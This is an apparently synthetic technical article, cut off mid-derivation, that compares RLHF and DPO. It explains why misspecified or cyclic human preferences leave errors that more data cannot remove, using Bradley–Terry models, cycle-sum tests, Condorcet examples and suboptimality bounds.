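# Non-realisable rewards in preference learning: when RLHF and DPO keep an error that more data cannot remove

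## Learning from pairwise comparisons and the sources of error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements in two stages. If the scoring function from the first stage cannot express what people value, an error remains however many judgements are collected. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* that direct preference optimization (DPO), a one-stage method, can escape this error. Their argument covers preferences that follow a true score the learner cannot represent. People also use the word "inconsistent" for preferences that no score could reproduce, and DPO has this problem too.

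Developers use RLHF and DPO late in a language model's training, when it already produces fluent answers, to make good answers more common. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, and absolute scores are hard to collect, but most people can say which of two replies to the same prompt they prefer. These choices form the preference data. Each record holds a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and the rejected response $y_l$. Researchers tried RLHF on video games and simulated robots before OpenAI applied it to summarisation and then to InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. DPO dates from 2023, and open-source developers adopted it quickly because it is much simpler to implement.

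### The Bradley–Terry model and the two stages of RLHF

To learn from choices one needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, a single number, and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

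When two responses have equal rewards, the judge picks each with probability 0.5. When the rewards differ by 1, the judge picks the better response with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and when they differ by 2, the probability is about 0.88. Some disagreement between judges, or between one judge's choices on different days, is therefore expected and doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

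This formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons can never determine the absolute level of the reward. The differences also add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap in reward is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. Real judges may not follow this pattern, and may even produce a preference cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

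In its first stage RLHF fits a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt one number. Training searches some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ for the member that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average of

$$L(r) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the data. This is ordinary logistic regression on pairs. In practice developers usually start from the language model itself and add a layer that outputs a single number.

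The second stage trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. With $\hat r$ for the fitted reward, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

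Here $\mu$ is the reference policy, the model before this training, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it. The temperature $\beta$ controls the strength of the KL penalty. This helps because the reward model was trained on responses similar to those of $\mu$, so its scores become less reliable as $\pi$ moves away from $\mu$. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers typically optimise this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which must repeatedly generate and score new responses. This takes a lot of compute, and training is often unstable.

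### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt and write the objective, for any reward $r$, as one sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

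The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to 1. Divide it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and it becomes one:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is now $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi_r$, which is the reference policy $\mu$ with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. If there are only two responses, equally likely under $\mu$, and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, and with odds of about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

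This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round that by running it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term is the same for every response to the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses. Substitute the expression for both rewards and $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

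$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\mu(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\mu(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

The last step puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$ and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. The DPO loss is the average over the data of

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mu(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\mu(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

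The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$ is the policy's implicit reward. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and training has so far doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B. The implicit rewards then differ by $0.5 \log 4 \approx 0.69$, which corresponds to judges choosing A two-thirds of the time. If judges actually choose A 73% of the time, widening the gap lowers the loss further.

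Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables loses no generality, provided $\mu$ gives every response some probability. Every reward is, up to a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward of some policy. That policy could be any distribution over responses, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only a small subset of these distributions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) base their whole criticism of DPO on this limitation in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

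### The same loss over two classes

Compare $L_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ with the loss $L$ for the reward model and they turn out to be the same function. Reward fitting minimises $L$ over the class $\mathcal{F}$ of reward models. DPO minimises $L$ over the class of implicit rewards,

$$\mathcal{R}_\Pi = \left\{\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\mu} \;:\; \pi \in \Pi\right\},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the network can represent. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, set up their comparison in this way. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that when the two classes coincide, RLHF and DPO-style training arrive at the same policy. Their cleanest version assumes perfect optimisation and has no reference policy. With a reference policy they need a further assumption, that $\Pi$ contains the policy one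 would get by minimising the DPO loss over all policies.

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, any difference between the methods must come from what the reward class $\mathcal{F}$ and the policy class $\Pi$ contain. RLHF first fits a reward model $\hat r$ in $\mathcal{F}$ to the data, then chooses the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\hat r})$. DPO fits a policy in $\Pi$ directly to the data. Swamy and colleagues point out that passing the data through a reward model can lose information and cannot create any, so one might expect DPO to be safer.

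DPO still has a reward, though, as a property of the policy. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) identify two approximations in RLHF. It turns comparisons between responses into one score per response, and it relies on a reward model trained on finite data to generalise to whatever the policy produces. They say DPO avoids the second but keeps the first. This slightly understates DPO's reliance on generalisation, because its implicit reward is also learned from finite data and the policy still has to behave sensibly on prompts with no comparisons. But they are right that DPO keeps the single score, which is why it doesn't help when no reward can represent the preferences.

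### Estimation error, approximation error and the KL projection

A reward or a policy is realisable when the learner's class contains it. Nika and colleagues, for example, use rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features of the prompt and response. If length is the only feature, such a reward can favour long or short answers but cannot rank medium-length answers highest, so the true reward of a judge who likes those best is outside the class.

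Fitting a straight line to curved data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses the straight line with the smallest average squared error. With ten noisy points, the line's tilt depends on the noise. With a million evenly spread points, the line settles on $y = x - 1/6$, which is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle.

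The distance from the line fitted to ten points to $y = x - 1/6$ is estimation error, which comes from finite data and shrinks as data accumulate. The distance from $y = x - 1/6$ to the curve is approximation error, which comes from restricting the class to lines. Allowing parabolas would bring it to zero but add one more coefficient to estimate.

The fitted line also depends on where the points lie. Its slope approaches 0.5 if they all come from the left half of the interval and 1.5 if they all come from the right half. If the true function were a straight line, either half would give the same line with enough data. When the model class does not contain the true function, the result can depend on where the data were sampled, however much there is.

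Maximum likelihood behaves the same way, with KL divergence in place of squared error. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short argument. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood of a candidate distribution $f$ approaches its expected value under the true distribution $g$. That expected value equals a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f)$, so in the limit the candidate with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence from $g$. This candidate is called the KL projection of $g$ onto the class. The argument needs a unique closest member and some regularity conditions, for which the standard reference is Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" in Econometrica (1982).

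With preference data, the projection carries weights. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO with unlimited data picks the implicit reward $r$ in $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\big\|\, P_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares that pair, and $P_{r^*}$ and $P_r$ are the Bradley–Terry probabilities under the true and the candidate reward. Since the loss is the same, the formula also describes reward fitting, with $\mathcal{F}$ in the place of $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$. If the class contains the true reward, the sum can reach zero and the weights stop mattering, so long as the comparisons link all the responses. Otherwise the learner has to trade accuracy on one pair against accuracy on another, and the counts set the exchange rate.

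Their example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with true rewards 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy makes all three equally likely, and the trainable policy has a single parameter $\theta$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, respectively. Raising $\theta$ favours the middle response over the best one, and lowering it does the reverse. No value of $\theta$ puts the three in the right order. The table gives the preference probabilities that the DPO solution implies for different mixes of pairs, with unlimited data that follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

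| Pairs in the dataset | Middle over best | Middle over worst | Best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| Only middle and worst | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Only middle and best | 27% | 38% | 62% |
| Only best and worst | 2% | 12% | 88% |
| All three pairs equally | 30% | 40% | 60% |

Training on comparisons of a single pair fits that pair exactly but causes errors elsewhere. Gopalan and colleagues concentrate on the case where most comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. DPO then makes the best response less likely than it was under the reference policy, and the average true reward falls below its starting value. This happens even with perfectly consistent judges and unlimited data, because the policy class is too small. Nika and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the class contains the optimal policy.

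### The suboptimality gap

What matters in the end is how good the policy's responses are. Write $V(\pi)$ for the average true reward of the responses that $\pi$ produces. The suboptimality gap that Nika and colleagues use is the shortfall from the best policy of all,

$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi).$$

RLHF and DPO do not aim at $V$, however. They aim at the penalised objective, so there is also a regularised gap, in which $\mathcal{V}(\pi) = V(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$ takes the place of $V$:

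$$\mathcal{G}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathcal{V}(\pi') - \mathcal{V}(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{r^*}).$$

The last equality follows from the derivation of DPO, where the penalised objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times this divergence. Shi and colleagues judge policies by the penalised value $\mathcal{V}$ and analyse the loss that persists with infinite data separately from the loss due to a finite sample.

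The gap $G$ and the regularised gap $\mathcal{G}$ can differ substantially. If two responses have true rewards 1 and 0 and are equally likely under $\mu$, then at $\beta = 1$ a learner that makes no errors learns a policy that produces the better response 73% of the time. Its regularised gap is zero, but $G$ is 0.27 because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same learner has a $G$ of about 0.00005. Nika and colleagues include the difference $G(\pi) - \mathcal{G}(\pi)$ as a separate term in their bounds.

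Now suppose that the features of the reward model are identical for the two responses. Every reward in $\mathcal{F}$ then gives them the same score, so the second stage of RLHF leaves the policy at $\mu$. At $\beta = 1$, $G = 0.5$ and $\mathcal{G} \approx 0.12$, however many comparisons are collected. DPO on the same data brings $\mathcal{G}$ down to zero as the number of comparisons grows, if its policy class can raise the probability of one response and lower that of the other.

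## Two ways a reward can fail to fit preferences

In the example of two responses with identical features, judges followed a true reward that the reward model could not express. Judges can also choose in ways that no reward expresses, whatever features the model has, so a larger reward model fixes only the first problem.

Both failures are defined by the preference probabilities that unlimited data would reveal. The reward is outside the class if some function $r^*$ reproduces these probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula for every prompt and every pair of responses, but no function in $\mathcal{F}$ does. No reward exists if no function, inside or outside $\mathcal{F}$, reproduces them in this way. This second failure is a property of the recorded choices, and the people who made them may well have stable values.

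Nika and colleagues measure the first kind of failure with a mismatch coefficient, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. If it is 0.1, some reward in the class is within 0.1 of the true reward on every prompt and response. This measure is slightly too strict, because adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt can raise $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ without changing any preference.

For the judge who likes medium-length answers best, adding squared length as a second feature may be enough to fit the preferences, and a large network could learn a more complicated reward function. The most flexible reward model is a lookup table with a separate adjustable number for each prompt-response pair. It can represent every possible $r^*$, so it always avoids the first kind of failure.

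The second kind of misfit can occur even when the reward is a table with a separate entry for each response. With $n$ responses to a prompt, the table has only $n-1$ free numbers, because predicted preferences depend only on differences between rewards, but it has to fit a preference probability for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Three responses give two free numbers for three probabilities, and ten responses give nine for 45. The table can fit them all only if the probabilities satisfy certain constraints.

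### The cycle-sum test

These constraints are simplest in log-odds. Write

$$\ell(A,B) = \log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}$$

for two responses to the same prompt. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 has the form $\sigma(\ell)$, and Bradley–Terry is the special case where $\ell(A,B)$ splits into $r(A) - r(B)$. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that such a reward exists if and only if

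$$\ell(y_1,y_2) + \ell(y_2,y_3) + \cdots + \ell(y_k,y_1) = 0$$

for every cycle of responses in which each neighbouring pair has comparisons. The proof assumes that the comparisons link all the responses.

If a reward fits the preferences, the log-odds around any cycle sum to zero, because each response's reward is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, we can construct a reward. We set one response's reward to 0 and find the others by adding the log-odds along chains of comparisons. Any two chains to the same response together form a cycle, so they give it the same reward.

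Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) already studied this condition for ranking problems in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, where they compare it to currency arbitrage. If a trader can exchange one currency for a second, the second for a third and the third for the first, and end up with more than at the start, no list of prices is consistent with all three exchange rates. The logarithms of the exchange rates correspond to log-odds in preference learning.

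When every pair has comparisons, checking the triangles is enough to show that every loop sums to zero. It isn't enough when some pairs are missing, and Jiang and colleagues draw a case where every triangle sums to zero but a loop of six does not. A dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt has no loops to check. A lookup table fits it whatever the judges think, so passing the test is no evidence that their preferences fit a reward. With finite data, sampling noise also keeps the sums from being exactly zero, so the test has to be whether they are larger than chance would produce.

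The standard example of failure is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, which Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) apply to language models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. In the example, three annotators each rank three responses.

| Annotator's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
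| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Winner's share | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

Each annotator is perfectly consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The odds are 2 to 1 each time, so each log-odds is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and the cycle sum is about 2.08. A reward would have to satisfy

$$r(A) = r(B) + 0.693 = r(C) + 1.386 = r(A) + 2.08,$$

which is impossible. Put differently, A's record against B and B's record against C imply under Bradley–Terry that A beats C 80% of the time, and in fact A wins 33%. A larger network has the same difficulty, because any ranking of the three gets at least one pair wrong. On a test set of cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than random guessing.

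Real data can suffer from both kinds of failure, and Jiang and colleagues provide a way to separate the amounts. They split the log-odds into a part $\ell^{\mathrm{pot}}$ that comes from a reward and a cyclic part $\ell^{\mathrm{cyc}}$ at right angles to it. If $f$ is the set of log-odds that some candidate reward implies, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|\ell - f\|^2 = \|\ell^{\mathrm{cyc}}\|^2 + \|\ell^{\mathrm{pot}} - f\|^2,$$

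where the squared length adds up squares over pairs, weighted by how often the data compare them. A large enough class $\mathcal{F}$ brings the last term to zero. The cyclic term doesn't depend on $\mathcal{F}$ at all, and in Condorcet's example it accounts for everything. Maximum likelihood uses KL divergence and not squared distance, but Xing shows that the two nearly agree when the log-odds are small.

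### Weaker assumptions than Bradley–Terry

The cycle-sum test applies only to Bradley–Terry rewards. Preferences that fail it can still fit a reward under a different rule for turning rewards into choices. Thurstone's 1927 model, for example, uses $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve $\sigma$. More generally, one can write $P(A \succ B) = F(r(A) - r(B))$ for some non-decreasing link function $F$ with $F(-t) = 1 - F(t)$.

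Still weaker assumptions drop the reward and keep only some form of transitivity. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) orders the common assumptions by strength, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) concisely defines the three transitivity conditions. The table lists the assumptions from strongest to weakest, except that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone are alternatives at the same level. The last column shows what each assumption implies if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time.

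| Assumption | Requirement | How often A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Reward with link $\sigma$ | 97% |
| Thurstone | Reward with link $\Phi$ | 98% |
| Some link function | Reward with any valid $F$ | At least 90% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the two win rates | At least 90% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the two win rates | At least 80% |
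| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half | At least 50% |
| Arbitrary preferences | None | Anything |

In the Thurstone case, the misfit comes from the link function. The log-odds from A to B and from B to C add up to 3.58, but the log-odds from A to C are 4.07, so the cycle sum is −0.48. No Bradley–Terry reward fits these preferences, but a Thurstone reward does, and the cycle sum is zero if the test uses $\Phi^{-1}$ of the probabilities instead of their log-odds. Changing the loss would therefore help here, while training a larger reward model with the usual loss would not.

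An unspecified link function is no more restrictive than strong stochastic transitivity when there are three responses, but it is more restrictive when there are four. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows this with an example about cars. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort declines in the same order. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses somewhat randomly by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4.

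Suppose these choices came from a reward through some link function. Since car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, we have $r_1 - r_2 > r_3 - r_4$. Rearranging gives $r_1 - r_3 > r_2 - r_4$, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 beats car 4 with probability 1. No single score per car can therefore reproduce the buyer's preferences, even though they are strongly transitive. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for any number of items greater than or equal to four, some strongly transitive preferences are at least a fixed average distance from every model of this type.

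### When a reward can give the right order

The cars do have an obvious ranking, 1, 2, 3, 4, and a reward of 4, 3, 2, 1 reproduces it but gets the probabilities wrong. If only the order matters, a much weaker condition is enough for a reward to exist.

Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures a set of preferences if, for every pair of responses, it gives the higher score to the one that wins more than half the comparisons. They assume there are no exact ties, but they don't assume a particular link function. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, meaning a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next. In the table above, this condition separates weak stochastic transitivity from arbitrary preferences.

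A reward rules out such a loop, because scores cannot keep falling and return to where they started. Conversely, if there is no loop, some response beats all the others. Otherwise, one could start at any response, move to one that beats it, and keep going until a response came up twice, completing a loop. We can then build a reward by giving the unbeaten response the highest score, removing it, and repeating with the rest.

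Liu and colleagues also show that any Condorcet cycle implies a cycle of only three responses. If the shortest cycle had more than three, there would always be a shorter one. If its third response is preferred to its first, the first three form a cycle, and if the first is preferred to the third, the second can be dropped. This argument assumes no ties. With ties, four responses can form a cycle that contains no three-response cycle, if the first ties with the third and the second ties with the fourth.

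The theorem is sometimes easy to overinterpret. If there are no majority cycles, a correctly ordered reward exists, but fitting Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood won't necessarily find it. Liu and colleagues' main impossibility result, that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, also depends on assumptions about how annotators' rankings vary.

### Which inconsistencies do harm

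Bradley–Terry can fit preferences even when annotators disagree a good deal. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the underlying assumption that each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

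Raw records can contain cycles even when a reward fits the preferences exactly. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and a fresh judge compares each pair once, the three choices form a cycle about 13% of the time. If the rewards are equal, they do so 25% of the time. Bradley–Terry requires only that both directions of the cycle be equally likely. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) approaches the question this way. For three responses, this condition is equivalent to the cycle-sum test, because the sum is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Condorcet's example fails this test, since a fresh annotator for each pair produces the cycle from A to B to C 30% of the time and the reverse cycle 4% of the time.

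Careless labelling is an intermediate case. If 10% of the labels are random, responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 produce a cycle sum of about 0.09. The damage is small because the preferences still rank the responses in the right order, and a link function that allows for the random labels would fit them perfectly.

Pooling people with different preferences can do more harm. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that the pooled preferences of several groups may not follow Bradley–Terry even when each group's preferences do. Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have 0, 2 and 0. The first group prefers A to B 88% of the time and the second 12%, so A and B tie overall. To fit this tie, a single reward would have to give A and B the same value, and would therefore predict that they beat C equally often. But B beats C 88%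 of the time, and A beats C only 74% of the time.

Raheja and Pochhi list cyclic preferences and differences between annotators as separate violations of Bradley–Terry, but Condorcet's example involves both. It also illustrates a result they cite from Qin and colleagues, that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the types of annotator who made them. One undecided person who chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, would produce the same pairwise data as the example's three people with fixed rankings. Distinguishing the two cases requires having the same person rank at least three responses.

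Even when pooled preferences have a clear order, that order may differ from the one given by average reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for the missing information about who is judging. It shows that without this information, preference learning recovers something like a Borda count, which scores a response by how often it beats the alternatives. This gives too little weight to strong preferences, such as those of the minority of low-income students in the paper's example, who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid.

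Jiang and colleagues point out that a single person can also produce a cycle by using several criteria. Suppose one judge's rankings of three responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity match the rankings of Condorcet's three annotators, and the judge always picks the response that is better on two of the three criteria. Even with this clear, consistent rule, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

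Uneven attention is less obvious. Xing supposes that judges have a true reward $R$, the verdict they would reach after careful thought, but that their choices follow

$$\ell(A,B) = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,\big(R(A) - R(B)\big).$$

The multiplier $\beta_{AB}$ measures how much attention the pair gets (it is unrelated to the temperature $\beta$), and $\eta_{AB}$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first response. If attention is the same for all pairs and there are no defaults, the choices follow Bradley–Terry with a rescaled reward, so the fitted reward ranks responses correctly. If judges also have a fixed liking for some formats, Bradley–Terry still fits perfectly, but the fitted reward includes that liking, so the cycle-sum test can pass even though the reward is wrong.

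When attention varies between pairs, the test generally fails. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Judges easily see that B is better than C but tend to miss what makes A better than either. At one setting of the example, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority is correct on every pair and there is no Condorcet cycle, so by Liu and colleagues' theorem a correctly ordered reward exists. But the cycle sum is 2.0, and fitting Bradley–Terry to equal numbers of each pair gives rewards of about 0.98, 1.11 and 0. B gets the highest reward because its frequent wins over C outweigh its losses to A.

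Xing also shows that the comparisons cannot determine which explanation is right. A near-even split, for example, may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to see. For any proposed reward, some choice of defaults reproduces the data, so a larger network, a prior over rewards or more labels of the same kind cannot recover the true reward without further assumptions.

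Nika and colleagues assume that preferences follow Bradley–Terry with a latent true reward $r^*$, then let $r^*$ fall outside a class of linear rewards, so their theorem concerns only the first kind of failure. If no true reward exists, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is undefined, and so is the suboptimality gap, which is a difference in average true reward. One could take a reward from elsewhere, such as the average over annotators or Xing's careful verdict, but the comparisons would no longer follow from it in the way the proof requires. DPO does not avoid this problem, because differences in its implicit reward sum to zero around every cycle, just as a reward model's do.

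## The theorem that gives RLHF a fixed error and DPO a shrinking one

The judge who likes medium-length answers best gives a small example in which RLHF keeps an error and DPO does not. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, short, medium and long, with true rewards 0, 1 and 0. The reward model has a single feature, length, which equals 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three responses. Its reward is $r_\omega = \omega \times \text{length}$, and the slope $\omega$ is its only adjustable parameter. The reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, and each pair of responses appears equally often in the dataset.

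Judges choose the medium response over the short one 73% of the time, which favours a positive slope. They also choose it over the long one 73% of the time, which favours a negative slope by the same amount, and they split evenly between short and long. With unlimited data, the average loss is one third of

$$-\log\sigma(\omega/2) - \log\sigma(-\omega/2) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(\omega) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\omega).$$

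This sum is convex and stays the same if $\omega$ changes sign, so its minimum is at $\omega = 0$. The standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.1 with 800 comparisons and about 0.01 with 80,000. In the limit, all three responses get a reward of 0, so the second stage of RLHF optimises only the KL penalty. At any fixed temperature, it therefore returns the reference policy, whose average true reward is 1/3. The best policy has an average true reward of 1, so the suboptimality gap is 2/3.

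Even a lucky sample can't raise the medium response's probability above a third. With slope $\omega$ and temperature $\beta$, the policy's probabilities for the short, medium and long responses are proportional to $1$, $e^{\omega/2\beta}$ and $e^{\omega/\beta}$. The middle number is the geometric mean of the other two, so it is never more than their average. Lowering the temperature makes things worse because it amplifies the noise in the slope. If the slope happens to be 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.01$ the policy produces the long response 99% of the time.

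With the same data and a policy that can assign the three responses any probabilities, DPO learns probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^{1/\beta}$ and $1$. The medium response gets 58% at $\beta = 1$ and over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$, so the gap falls from 0.42 to about 0.0001. These figures assume unlimited data, but 800 comparisons are enough to estimate the medium response's advantage with a standard error of about 0.11, which hardly changes the result at $\beta = 0.1$.

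RLHF's second stage could also represent this policy. The data clearly show that judges prefer the medium response, but no slope can represent that preference, so the policy never learns it.

### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

Nika and colleagues derive bounds for a more general setting with the same contrast. They take finite sets of prompts and responses, true rewards between 0 and 1, and a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry. The reward class $\mathcal{F}$ and the policy class $\Pi$ consist of

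$$r_\omega(x,y) = \omega^\top \phi(x,y), \qquad \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top \psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta^\top \psi(x,y')}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of $d_R$ fixed features and $\psi$ is a list of $d_P$ fixed features, and the two lists may differ. Training adjusts only the weights $\omega$ and $\theta$. The feature vectors have length at most 1, $\omega$ has length at most $F$, and $\theta$ has length at most $B$. A policy of this form is called log-linear because the logarithm of its probabilities is a weighted sum of features, up to a constant for each prompt.

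Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the same linear rewards and explain that, for language models, the features usually come from a pre-trained network with its last layer removed. Fitting a linear reward model then means training a new last layer and freezing the rest. They note that the earlier layers of InstructGPT's reward model could also be trained.

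The three-response example has $d_R = 1$. If the policy has a separate feature for each response, its only restriction is the bound $B$ on its weights.

### The bounds when the reward is in the class

Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that RLHF learns, $\tilde\pi$ for the one that DPO learns, and $D(\pi) = G(\pi) - \mathcal{G}(\pi)$ for the difference between the ordinary and the regularised gap. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{F}$ and both methods optimise perfectly, Nika and colleagues show that, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

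$$G(\hat\pi) \lesssim D(\hat\pi) + \Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad G(\tilde\pi) \lesssim D(\tilde\pi) + \Lambda_P\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

The coverage numbers $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ are large when the compared responses barely differ along some combination of features. For example, if every comparison is between two answers of equal length, the data contain no information about the weight on length. The paper also gives lower bounds of the same order for worst-case problems.

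For RLHF, the proof measures how much the policy loses by optimising the fitted reward $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. Let $\mathcal{V}_r(\pi)$ be the penalised value of $\pi$ when $r$ is the reward. Adding and subtracting the values under $\hat r$ gives

$$\mathcal{G}(\hat\pi) = \big[\mathcal{V}_{r^*}(\pi_{r^*}) - \mathcal{V}_{\hat r}(\pi_{r^*})\big] + \big[\mathcal{V}_{\hat r}(\pi_{r^*}) - \mathcal{V}_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\mathcal{V}_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - \mathcal{V}_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

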